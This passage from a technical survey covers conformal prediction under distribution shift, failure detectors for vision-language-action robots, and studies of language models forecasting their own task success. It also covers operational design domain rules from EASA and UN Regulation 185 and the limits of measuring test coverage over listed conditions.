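Weighting the calibration cases reduces precision. Suppose 10 of 100 cases are from the night and 90 from the day, and the robot moves to a building where half of its work is at night. Each night case gets a weight of 5 and each day case 0.56. A standard formula that Tibshirani and colleagues use estimates the effective sample size by dividing the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. Here the result is about 36, so the 100 weighted cases give roughly as much precision as 36 unweighted ones.

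The developer also has to know the weights. In the wing experiment, the researchers created the shift, so they could calculate the weights exactly. Elsewhere the developer must estimate them from unlabelled inputs, which is difficult for images, as the comparison of X-rays from different hospitals showed. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses similar weights for label shift, but the developer still has to decide which kind of shift has occurred.

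*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) makes no assumption about the data at all. It adjusts the working error level α_t after every case:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

Here α is the target miss rate, γ is a small step size, and err_t is 1 if the last set missed the correct answer and 0 if it did not. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the working level by 0.009, which makes the next sets larger. Each hit raises it by 0.001, so nine hits cancel one miss.

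The working level always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. If it falls below 0, the set includes every answer and cannot miss the correct one, so the level rises again. If it exceeds 1, the set is empty and must miss, so the level falls. Adding up the adjustments then shows that the error rate over T cases differs from the target by at most (1 + γ)/(γT), however the inputs or answers change. With γ = 0.01, that is about one percentage point after 10,000 cases.

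The guarantee covers only the long-run average. A robot that got the last tenth of its tasks wrong every day and the rest right would satisfy it. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) therefore calls this a weaker guarantee, and *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) derives bounds for shorter stretches of time. The method also needs the correct answer after every case. A weather forecaster gets it the next day, but a robot that acts without asking may never find out which step its owner wanted.

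### Watching a robot that has no written plan

KnowNo can check the plan because the language model writes it down. Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, a single network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. *SAFE* (2025) reports that such models succeed on as many as 80% to 90% of attempts at tasks they trained on, but on only 30% to 60% at new ones. The paper proposes a failure detector, also called SAFE, that uses the model's internal values to score, at each moment, how likely the current attempt is to fail. The robot can then stop, back up or call for help.

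SAFE learns from successful and failed attempts at several tasks. The researchers tested it in simulation with three robot models, using ten long household tasks from the LIBERO benchmark and eight simpler tasks from another benchmark. They always left some tasks out of the detector's training. The version that did better on new tasks averaged an AUROC of 0.81 on familiar tasks and 0.78 on new ones.

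Detectors that measured how close the internal values were to those of earlier successes and failures did worse on new tasks. On the simpler benchmark, the score of a detector based on Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.53 on new ones, while SAFE's fell only from 0.90 to 0.85. A robot built to follow new instructions will often handle unfamiliar situations well.

SAFE uses a form of conformal prediction to set an alarm threshold that varies over time. It calibrates the threshold on scores from successful attempts, so that a new successful attempt has at most a chosen probability, such as 10%, of ever crossing it. This limits false alarms, but not the share of failures that the detector misses. The calibration attempts come from familiar tasks, so the limit on false alarms is not guaranteed to hold for new ones.

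Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, also found a weakness in SAFE's training, which labels every moment of a failed attempt as failing, even the beginning, when the robot may be doing everything right. Their detector first learns from warning signs in the movements, such as freezing, jerking or sudden changes of plan. People then mark the moment of failure in the attempts the detector is least certain about. Ma and colleagues report better detection with all three robot models they tried. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), by contrast, needs no failed attempts for training.

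In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a failure detector called VLA-TuG. An alarm is most useful before the robot fails, so they trained the detector only on the part of each failed attempt before the failure. They compared it with SAFE on simulated tasks and a real robot. The table gives the percentage of failures each detector caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%. A detector that caught failures only as often as it raised false alarms would score 20.

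| What was new | VLA-TuG, familiar tasks | VLA-TuG, new tasks | SAFE, familiar tasks | SAFE, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task | 67.9 | 40.2 | 64.6 | 40.4 |
| The combination of skill and objects | 67.0 | 47.0 | 64.7 | 41.2 |
| The skill itself | 67.8 | 39.0 | 62.5 | 30.1 |
| The task, on a real robot | 47.6 | 25.8 | 44.5 | 25.1 |

Both detectors gave much less early warning on new tasks, and little on the real robot. The failure times are also approximate, because Podolinsky and colleagues had an AI model, Gemini, label them from video.

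Their main advance is using Learn-then-Test, a method that searches for a threshold that limits false alarms and also ensures that the detector catches a chosen share of failures in time, both with 90% confidence. If the calibration data cannot support both requirements, the method returns no threshold, so operators learn before deploying the robot that the detector lacks this guarantee. This happened in 4 to 7 of 14 experiments, for false-alarm limits from 15% to 50%.

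When the method returned a threshold, both limits held in every experiment on familiar tasks. On new tasks, where the proof no longer applies, the false-alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of those experiments, depending on the limit chosen. Ordinary conformal thresholds met that limit in 57% to 71% of experiments on familiar tasks and in at most 21% on new tasks. Their guarantee is an average over calibration sets, so they can miss the limit in individual experiments even on familiar tasks. Podolinsky and colleagues describe these percentages as trends because there were only 14 experiments.

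With both rates under control, the operator can also work out how far to trust an alarm. If a robot fails in a share π of its attempts, and the detector catches at least a share β of failures and raises false alarms in at most a share α of successes, then the share of alarms that are correct is at least

πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α).

The share of a failure detector's alarms that are correct depends on how often the robot fails. Among Ma and colleagues' robot models, OpenVLA failed in 46% of attempts and π₀ in 19% on the same ten tasks. If a detector caught 60% of failures and raised false alarms in 20% of successful attempts, about 72% of its alarms would be correct for OpenVLA, but only about 41% for π₀. As robots improve, a larger share of the same detector's alarms are false, and the people who answer them have more reason to stop paying attention.

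## Language models asked to predict their own success

SAFE and VLA-TuG warn of failure after a robot has begun a task. An operator deciding whether to send the robot needs a forecast beforehand, preferably with the conditions it depends on. DARPA (2019), the US military's research agency, announced the Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) programme to develop systems that could supply both. *CAML* describes the aim as a system with a record of its abilities, the conditions in which it learned them and the situations to which they apply.

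### What the programme paid for

SRI International, Raytheon BBN, Teledyne and BAE Systems won contracts worth a total of $20.9 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence*. The plan was three years of research and one year of demonstrations.

BAE Systems' *MindfuL™ technology to provide transparency and build user trust* (2020) gives examples of the intended output. In one, the system states that it has avoided obstacles 1,000 times in sunny, dry surroundings, with more than 99% accuracy. In another, it states that it has done only 100 runs in rain, with 80% accuracy, and recommends that a person take over. These statements are close to entries on a data sheet, but 100 runs is not many. Even if the runs were independent, Langford's bound would allow a true error rate in rain of up to about 32%.

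To produce such statements, BAE's software stores past scenes and how well the system did in each. It groups features of the surroundings into topics such as "dark" or "rain", compares a new scene with the stored ones and alerts the operator if the difference is statistically significant. Avionics International's *Understanding Competencies of Machine Learning Systems and Building Human-AI Trust* (2020) says the programme is less concerned with certification than with helping operators choose a system and know when to intervene.

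*Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022) reports BAE's results for a network that estimated the distance to obstacles in simulated driving images. The software identified more than 95% of the conditions that affected the network's performance. Its performance estimates scored 99% when it used the full set of learned conditions, but 80% when it had to summarise them in a few combinations. Ryan and McDermid's proposal depends on translating a network's limits into terms people use, and in this test the translation made the estimates worse. The simulator had a fixed list of conditions, including rain, snow and night, and the paper gives no figures for conditions outside that list.

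DARPA also funded work on robots that revise their forecasts during a task. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) describes a simulated robot that must deliver cargo to one of three goals without hitting too many craters. Before setting off, the robot simulates the journey to each goal and chooses the one with the best forecast. On the way, it compares what its sensors detect with what the simulation predicted, and makes a new forecast if the outcomes less likely than the one it observed had a total probability below 5%. For example, suppose the simulation gave a 70% chance of seeing no craters at some point, 20% of one, 7% of two and 3% of three. If the robot sees two, the only less likely outcome is three, at 3%, so it makes a new forecast. When the obstacles moved during the journey, this robot made significantly more deliveries than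 one that forecast only at the start. However, its internal model was a copy of the simulated world, apart from obstacles it had not yet seen. The test therefore covered an out-of-date map but not a wrong model of how the robot moves.

### Ten tasks and three forecasters

A user can ask a large language model for the percentage chance that it will succeed at a task. That percentage needs checking against labelled cases, much as KnowNo needed them to turn a model's confidence into a threshold.

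Forecasts of a model's success are calibrated if the model solves about 80% of the tasks given an 80% chance of success, and likewise for every other percentage. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% for every task always scores 0.25.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Average forecast | Brier score | AUROC |
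|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% for five tasks, of which the model solves four; 40% for the rest, of which it solves two | 60% | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| B | 60% for all ten | 60% | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| C | 90% for the six it solves; 80% for the four it fails | 86% | 0.26 | 1.00 |

A and B are calibrated, but B's forecasts don't help in choosing between tasks. C is overconfident by 26 percentage points and has the worst Brier score, but it ranks the tasks perfectly. Someone who knew how C's earlier forecasts turned out could attempt only the tasks that C rates at 90%.

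In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to predict, before answering a question, how likely they were to answer it correctly. The researchers sampled many answers to each training question and used the share that were correct as the target. On new kinds of question, the forecasts still partly separated those the models could answer from those they could not, but they were poorly calibrated. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same target. If a model would answer a question correctly in 70% of attempts, the right forecast is 70%, whether or not the next attempt is correct.

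### Forecasts before the first attempt

In recent experiments, models forecast their success on longer tasks. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 programming tasks that typically require changes to several files. The forecasting model could read the code but not run or change it, and a separate copy of the same model then attempted the task. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) gave models only the description of a task to be done by typing commands in a terminal. It compared GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, with two models small enough to run on a consumer device.

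*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra on unsolved mathematical problems in geometric analysis. The model listed 100 conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. The researchers excluded 13, mostly because they were already solved or badly stated. The model settled nine of the other 87, and the proof checker Lean verified the results.

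| Model | Tasks | Average forecast | Success rate | AUROC | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 100 programming tasks | 70% | 35% | 0.62 | Kaddour and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Pro | the same | 99% | 22% | 0.53 | Kaddour and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | the same | 64% | 27% | 0.64 | Kaddour and colleagues |
| GLM-5.2 | 89 terminal tasks | about 77% | 62% | not given | Suvarna and colleagues |
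| Tmax-9B | the same | about 56% | 32% | not given | Suvarna and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-9B | the same | about 63% | 22% | not given | Suvarna and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | 87 open conjectures | 62% | 10% | 0.71 | Khaitan and colleagues |

Every model was overconfident. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's forecasts implied that it would solve about 54 conjectures, but it solved nine. Part of that gap probably comes from listing only the problems the model rated above 50%. If a model's estimates err in both directions, such a list will contain more overestimates than underestimates.

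The forecasts were still of some use for choosing problems. The model solved four of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70. With only nine successes, the size of that difference is uncertain. The AUROC values for the programming tasks are also uncertain. The 95% interval for GPT-5.2-Codex runs from 0.50, which is equivalent to random guessing, to 0.75.

On one terminal task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved the task in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Both forecasts may have reflected how manageable the task looked, with little adjustment for each model's own ability.

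More capable models are not reliably less overconfident. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) collected models' forecasts of their own success on 1,140 short Python tasks. Overconfidence fell steadily from weaker to stronger Claude models, but GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

Models can also be pessimistic about their own performance. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked newer models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, how long a task would take them. The forecasts were mostly too long, whereas people tend to underestimate how long their tasks will take.

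Models do not reliably get better at predicting their own success as a task progresses. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through a task to 17% at three quarters, but it fell slightly more on the tasks that succeeded than on those that failed. Barkan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked through 499 software tasks. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports average confidence of 77% halfway through long tasks, though only 31% of those tasks would succeed.

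Overconfidence is fairly easy to correct when results from similar tasks are available. Kaddour and colleagues took the forecasts that GPT-5.2-Codex made after reviewing finished solutions and fitted a curve to match them to the actual outcomes. This reduced the average gap between forecast and success rate from 42 points to one. Such a curve cannot change how the forecasts rank the tasks, so the AUROC stayed at 0.58. The correction also depends on the mix of tasks used to fit it. A curve fitted where the model solves 35% of tasks would still be far too optimistic for conjectures where it solves 10%.

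### Declining work

A forecast is useful if it leads a model to turn down tasks it would fail. Barkan and colleagues tested this by offering models a series of nine programming contracts. A model earned $1 for each success, lost $1 for each failure and could decline any contract. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. A model that accepted every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while one that forecast perfectly would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

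After seeing its earlier results, Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. Its ranking of the tasks did not improve, but the ranking it already had was good enough to raise profits once it became more cautious. GPT-4.1 barely changed its acceptance rate and made almost no profit. All the models made roughly rational choices given their stated forecasts, so the losses came mainly from forecasts that were too high. Barkan and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning because a model could otherwise have solved the task before making its forecast.

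Training can also teach a model more directly to decline questions. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained six small models to choose between attempting a question and passing it to a stronger system. They first had each model try every question five times to find out which ones it could solve, then rewarded it for choosing correctly.

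This training can also change the ability that the model is supposed to predict. When Yang and colleagues trained models to copy the correct choice, the models kept on average only 34% of their performance in mathematics and 20% in science. Training by reward preserved essentially all of it. In mathematics, one rewarded model chose correctly whether to attempt a question 87.8% of the time. A version trained on a stronger model's explanations chose correctly 79.0% of the time, although it attempted almost exactly the right number of questions. It could solve 81.8% of all the questions, so it would have chosen correctly more often by attempting every one. Yang and colleagues also report that the skill carried over to the new subjects and datasets they tried.

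### Forecasts from outside

A model can also forecast another model's success. *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk* (2026) describes the simplest arrangement, in which the prompt names the other model and asks how likely it is to succeed.

A second model is little help if it makes the same mistakes. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, the three models' forecasts fell on the same side of 50% for 87% of the tasks, but they were correct in only 13% of those cases. A stronger model seems better at judging finished work, though this requires running the attempts first. Suvarna and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B attempt each of 100 easier terminal tasks 32 times, then asked different models to pick the attempt most likely to have succeeded. A random pick succeeded 42% of the time, Qwen3.5-9B's own pick 54% and GLM-5.2's 65%. A perfect judge would have reached 85%.

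Another approach, used in a system that Lexin Zhou and colleagues published in 2025, compares what a task demands with what a model has managed before. A language model follows written rules to rate each question on 18 scales, such as how much specialist knowledge it requires. The tested model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. A separate program, trained on past results, uses a new question's 18 ratings to estimate the chance of success.

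Suppose a model's success rate falls to one half at level 4 for chemistry knowledge and at level 2 for logical reasoning. The model will probably fail a question rated 3 for chemistry and 4 for reasoning, and its profile identifies reasoning as the likely cause. Zhou and colleagues found that these forecasts were more accurate than those of less interpretable predictors, especially on new tasks and new benchmarks. The forecast can still be wrong when a question is hard for a reason that none of the scales measures, just as an ODD for TaxiNet could cover weather and daylight but leave out the aircraft's own shadow.

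A profile is also closer to a statement of conditions than a list of forecasts is, because a rule such as "This model usually fails above level 2 in reasoning" covers new questions, while a forecast of 75% for one conjecture covers only that conjecture. The experiments by Barkan, Kaddour, Suvarna, Khaitan and their colleagues all tested forecasts for single tasks, and the best results showed a moderate ability to rank tasks. None of the experiments had a model state a general rule about its competence and then tested that rule on new tasks.

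### An ODD for a model with no fixed purpose

People could write the conditions instead, as they do for cars. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposes ODDs for general-purpose models, including language models. The ODD would describe the application, the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm could arise, the groups that harm might affect and the assets at stake. Assessors would work through combinations of these to find hazards. For example, a skin cancer classifier might miss cancers in patients with darker skin because its training data included too few such patients.

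Khlaaf argues mainly that nobody can assess a model's risks without knowing its use, because the possible uses are too many. Aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and have no procedure for approving a generic vehicle. Assessors should likewise examine each intended application separately, without waiting for a way to evaluate a model on every possible task.

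This is persuasive for a company that builds one product on a general model, since the company can choose the application and test the product there. But the underlying model still has no ODD; only the product does. Someone using a general chatbot can move from a tax question to a medical one in the next sentence. A position sensor can easily enforce a geographical limit on a car, but deciding whether a request counts as "tax advice" usually takes another language model, which will make its own mistakes.

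Even a narrow application may be too broad to define where a model works. Khlaaf's list of domains includes science, technology, engineering and mathematics as a single entry. Geometric analysis is a small part of one of those subjects, and even there GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra solved nine problems and failed on 78 that it had selected as promising. An ODD that permitted "open conjectures in geometric analysis" would include all 87, both solved and unsolved. Khlaaf leaves estimating how often a hazard will occur to future research, so assessors can use the proposal to decide what to examine but not to determine where the model's answers will be right.

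## Aviation and road rules that require data to cover the domain

Aviation and road authorities have begun to write rules for machine learning systems. Like Khlaaf, they start from a written ODD. They also expect the developer to show that the data used for training or testing cover the whole ODD.

### What EASA expects of a dataset

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft designs in the EU. For cars, an ODD is the set of conditions a system is designed to work in. According to Christensen and colleagues, EASA defines the term similarly but extends it to any machine-learning component. An aircraft's landing camera can therefore have its own ODD, separate from the limits on the aircraft.

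EASA set out its expectations in concept papers, which are guidance, not law. The first, in 2021, dealt with systems that assist a person, and the second, in 2024, added systems that work alongside a person. Under this guidance, a dataset should be complete, meaning it sufficiently covers the whole ODD, and representative, meaning its examples are distributed like the inputs the component will receive.

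The demands that data be complete and representative conflict. If one landing in a thousand involves snow and a strong crosswind, a representative set of 10,000 landings contains about ten of them, which is too few to learn from or to test on. A developer who adds 500 more such landings has a more complete dataset, but the error rate on it no longer estimates the error rate in service unless the extra landings get less weight.

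In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) quote guidance that requires test data to cover the whole operational design domain (ODD) "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". They interpret this as requiring evidence that no safety gaps remain, and point out that there is no agreed way to determine the necessary level. EASA suggests dividing the space of conditions into small boxes and checking how much data each one holds. It tried this in a 2023 report with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, but only for two lists of categories, mission patterns and operating environments, and it checked coverage by looking at a chart. According to Stefani and colleagues, the report does not specify how small the boxes should be.

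In November 2025, EASA moved from guidance towards rules with NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment on the trustworthiness of AI. The agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general provisions in the rules for particular areas of aviation. In 2026, Stefani and colleagues still assessed their work against the 2024 concept paper.

### UN Regulation No. 185

Road rules have moved faster. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum where governments agree on common vehicle standards. The forum adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). One text, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The other is a parallel technical regulation for countries such as the United States. Each of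 these countries decides afterwards whether to put it into national law, according to *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force, and a notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, still calls it a draft. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months, so it can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The official guidance on how to interpret it could be adopted in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

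Foretellix, a company that sells software for testing automated vehicles, describes the regulation as the first to make manufacturers prove that their tests cover the ODD. The passages quoted in Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* are less strict. They require the manufacturer to explain how it chose test scenarios "to provide reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries", and which method, metrics and targets it used to decide what was reasonable. This is data coverage applied to test scenarios. The quoted passages set no figure for it; the manufacturer proposes the measure, and the assessor judges whether it is adequate.

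Other documents support the looser reading. In UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explains that the rules rely on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service more than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". The European Commission's proposal for the guidance, *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), encourages manufacturers to justify the number of scenarios they chose and deletes an earlier reference to statistical methods for calculating a sample size. Foretellix also says that miles driven are not evidence under the standard, but none of the passages it quotes contains such a rule.

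Still, the quoted requirements are demanding:

- The manufacturer must describe how it identified and generated scenarios for normal driving, for critical situations and for failures of the system itself.
- The scenarios must include some in which the car has to begin a fallback response, and the evidence must extend to conditions at and beyond the boundaries of the ODD.
- Results from simulation, test tracks and public roads must together be sufficient to support the claims in the safety case.

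Assessors can then run their own tests. Another proposal, the European Commission's *ADS* (2026), would have them choose these tests from the ODD and from the manufacturer's scenarios and safety claims.

The draft definition in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* sets an ODD for each feature rather than for the car as a whole, so a car with one feature for motorways and another for parking would have two. Under a clarification proposed in SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a feature that leaves its ODD must aim to stop the vehicle in a safe place and obey traffic rules while doing so, whether or not someone in the car is supposed to be ready to take over.

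Many of the details are still undecided. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that summarises the working papers, lists a British paper from autumn 2026 on whether a feature should switch itself off after leaving its ODD and what a car without a driver should record. Another British paper identifies requirements in the regulation that have no matching provision for assessing them.

### Ninety-five trillion combinations

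EASA's "necessary" and the UN's "reasonable" both have to leave room for judgement, because an ODD can contain too many combinations of conditions to test. Suppose an ODD lists twenty conditions, such as rain, light, road width and traffic, and divides each into five levels. That gives 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, combinations. A simulator running a million tests every second would need about three years to try each one once, and nobody will ever collect real drives for all of them.

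The standard compromise in software testing is to test all pairs. Every pair of levels from two different conditions must occur together in at least one test, such as night with heavy rain, or heavy rain with a narrow road. Twenty conditions with five levels each form 190 pairs of conditions, and each of those has 25 pairs of levels, for a total of 4,750. Each test covers 190 of these, so the number of tests needed can be surprisingly small.

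Fifty tests are enough to cover every pair of levels for any two of twenty conditions with five levels each. Six conditions need only 25 tests, one for each pair of values a and b from 0 to 4. With the levels numbered 0 to 4, each test sets the six conditions to the remainders of a, b, a + b, a + 2b, a + 3b and a + 4b after division by 5. The levels of any two conditions determine a and b, so every pair of levels occurs in exactly one test. Twenty conditions can be placed in different squares of a six-by-six grid. In the first 25 tests, the six rows are set as the six conditions were, and each condition takes the level of its row. This covers any two conditions in different rows. The next 25 tests do the same with columns, which covers any two conditions in the same row.

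Cutting the number of tests from 95 trillion to fifty can miss failures that depend on three conditions at once. A camera might fail only when the sun is low, the road is wet and the car is heading west. There are 142,500 triples of levels, and fifty tests contain at most 57,000 of them, so at least 60% are never tested. Even a failure that needs only two conditions may get a single test, in which one of the other eighteen conditions hides it.

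All-pairs testing works well on ordinary software because many faults depend on only one or two settings. A neural network mixes all its inputs in every layer, and there is no reason to expect its failures to depend on only one or two of them.

### One sample in a cell

Even if a developer could run one test in every combination, or cell, each test would show only that the network was right at one point. To conclude anything about the rest of the cell, the developer would also need to know that the network's output changes slowly there.

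Suppose a network's score must stay above zero throughout a cell that spans 30 feet of altitude, and a test in the middle, 15 feet from each edge, gives a score of 0.3. If the score can change by at most 0.01 per foot, it is at least 0.15 everywhere in the cell, so one test is enough. If it can change by 0.05 per foot, the test guarantees a positive score only within 6 feet on either side. In general, a score of m guarantees a positive score within a distance of m/L, where L is the fastest the score can change. If L is unknown, the test guarantees nothing beyond the tested point.

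For a small network with a few physical inputs, such as the ACAS Xu networks, a verifier can find a limit on how fast the output changes with the input, or prove the property over the whole cell, and then the sample is no longer needed. Such a limit is much less useful for a network that takes camera images. Two photographs from the cell "dusk, wet road, light traffic" can differ in nearly every pixel, so even with a limit on how fast the output changes as pixels change, the output for one photograph is almost no guide to the output for the other.

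The alternative is to test each cell statistically. If 299 random tests from a cell produce no failures, the cell's failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. This method doesn't require L, but the tests must be drawn at random from the cell's inputs as they will occur in service, and it multiplies the work by 299.

### What 1.97 million rows covered

Stefani and colleagues studied VerticalCAS, an experimental collision avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend. Its five inputs also define its operational design domain (ODD), so in this case each cell of the ODD is a region of neighbouring inputs, and there are few enough cells to count.

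| Quantity | Range | Bins at first | Bins kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height between the two aircraft | −1,500 to 1,500 feet | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | nine possibilities | 9 | 1 |
| Combinations | | 55,296,000 | 192,000 |

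They then used two constraints to remove the cells they considered irrelevant. The first is how far an aircraft can climb or descend in the time available. At 3,200 feet per minute, it covers about 533 feet in ten seconds. If a level-flying intruder is 1,000 feet above it ten seconds before their closest approach, the two cannot come within 100 vertical feet of each other, the study's threshold for a near collision. The second removes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart. Together, these constraints cut the 192,000 cells by 60%, to 76,416.

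A cell counted as covered if at least one recorded state fell inside it. The team's earlier simulations had produced 1.97 million rows of data, which covered 2,001 of the 76,416 cells, or 2.6%. Before the constraints, the data had covered 6,455 cells, and the constraints excluded more than two-thirds of those. The team had run the simulations for other purposes, but the result shows that a large dataset can still leave most of the relevant cells empty.

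The program also lists the empty cells. An engineer can convert each one back into heights, speeds and times, simulate that encounter, add it to the data and rerun the count. This is the most practical part of the method, because it turns "the data are incomplete" into a list of 74,415 encounters to simulate. Running 299 random tests in each of the 76,416 cells would take about 23 million simulations, which is feasible, since Bak and Tran simulated 150 million encounters for ACAS Xu.

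It is harder to accept Stefani and colleagues' claim that their reduction discards no combination that matters for safety. Most of the reduction came from giving two of the five quantities a single bin each, which divided the number of cells by 288 before they applied any constraints. They gave the intruder's vertical speed one bin because their scenarios fixed it, so the count does not cover climbing intruders. They gave the previous advisory one bin because it does not describe the geometry of the encounter. But in the ACAS Xu prototype, the previous advisory helped decide which network gave the answer, so a test after one advisory did not test the networks used after the others. Restoring both quantities to their original resolution would raise the count from 76,416 cells to about 22 million, and allowing climbing intruders would raise it further by loosening the first constraint.

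The second constraint is also doubtful, because aircraft that are moving apart are safe only if the system doesn't redirect them. Bak and Tran found that ACAS Xu could turn an aircraft back towards the intruder, and a vertical system could do the same by directing a descending pilot to climb. The removed cells include those where this would happen.

Stefani and colleagues say that a filled cell shows only that somebody tested there. They borrow a model of software faults from J. M. Voas, in which a test reveals a fault only if it runs the faulty part, the fault corrupts the program's state, and the corruption reaches the output. Filling a cell meets the first condition. They describe data coverage as necessary but not sufficient for safety, which seems right.

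### Drawing the domain around the data

Four of the same researchers have proposed defining the operational design domain (ODD) from the data when the data cannot cover a predefined one. In this method, described by Christensen and colleagues, each recorded condition has an affinity that decreases with distance.

The affinity between a new condition and a recorded point is e^(−d²/2), where d is the distance between them divided by a width that depends on how close the point's neighbours are. At a distance of one width, the affinity is 0.61. To combine the affinities for several points, the method subtracts each from 1, multiplies the results, and subtracts the product from 1. A new condition one width from two recorded points therefore scores 1 − 0.39 × 0.39, or 0.85. If the threshold is 0.8, this condition is inside the ODD, while a condition one width from a single recorded point is outside.

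The threshold comes from conformal calibration on recorded conditions that the developer held back, much as KnowNo's did. The developer chooses what share of legitimate conditions the threshold may wrongly exclude. If the developer has examples of conditions that are definitely outside the domain, the program narrows the nearest widths until all of those examples fall below a lower limit.

An ODD drawn this way meets the demand for complete data almost automatically, because it leaves out any conditions for which there are no data. A developer with no recordings of snow gets an ODD without snow, which is far better than a written ODD that includes snow without data to support it. However, the demand then no longer tests anything. An authority would instead have to ask whether the ODD is large enough for the flights that airlines want to make, and whether the network is right inside it. Recorded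 flights through a region don't show that the network works there. The runway detector of Dario and colleagues, for example, was wrong on about a fifth of the images from inside its cone.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) takes a third approach, treating the ODD as a probability distribution over conditions instead of a region with a boundary. In the example of twenty conditions with five levels each, suppose that each condition is at its usual level 90% of the time, that the other four levels share the remaining 10% equally, and that the conditions are independent. A developer could then cover 95.7% of all driving by testing every combination with at most four unusual levels, about 1.3 million in total.

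The other 4.3% is spread over nearly all of the 95 trillion combinations. About one drive in 23 would meet one of these combinations, but hardly ever the same one twice. Real conditions are also not independent. Fog, cold and darkness tend to occur together, and the developer has to estimate such correlations from data that contain few examples of the rare combinations.

Stefani and colleagues point out that a distribution does not make the space smaller. Knowing which cells are improbable helps only if the authority lets the developer omit them, instead of requiring every cell regardless of likelihood. Someone then has to decide how improbable a cell must be to qualify. When a failure could kill hundreds of people, 4.3% is plainly too much to leave out.

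### Conditions nobody thought to list

Data coverage is counted only over the listed conditions. If a twenty-first condition matters but is not on the list, it has no effect on the measured coverage, so every cell may look full even though all the tests took place at a single level of that condition. The shadow that caused TaxiNet to err was an unlisted condition of this kind.

Manufacturers cannot list what they have not thought of, so regulators want systems monitored after approval. Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) reports that the parallel UN regulation requires manufacturers to monitor and report performance in service, and cars to carry a data storage system. In its concept paper, EASA also expects applicants to decide which data to record for a continuing safety assessment.

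The advantage of monitoring over the methods above is that it can work without the list. A European Commission paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs proposes indicators such as the distance to the vehicle ahead and the time to collision. On a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, these two indicators separated crashes from normal driving with AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.83. A car that keeps getting too close to the vehicle ahead triggers a warning whether the cause is rain, a shadow or something not on the list.

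But monitoring is slow to find rare conditions, and until it does, the errors they cause happen on roads with people on them, as they did before Waymo's recalls in 2026. If an unlisted condition causes a dangerous error once in ten million miles on average, there is a 37% chance that a fleet will drive its first ten million miles without that error. Ten million miles without a report would therefore be weak evidence that the ODD is sound.

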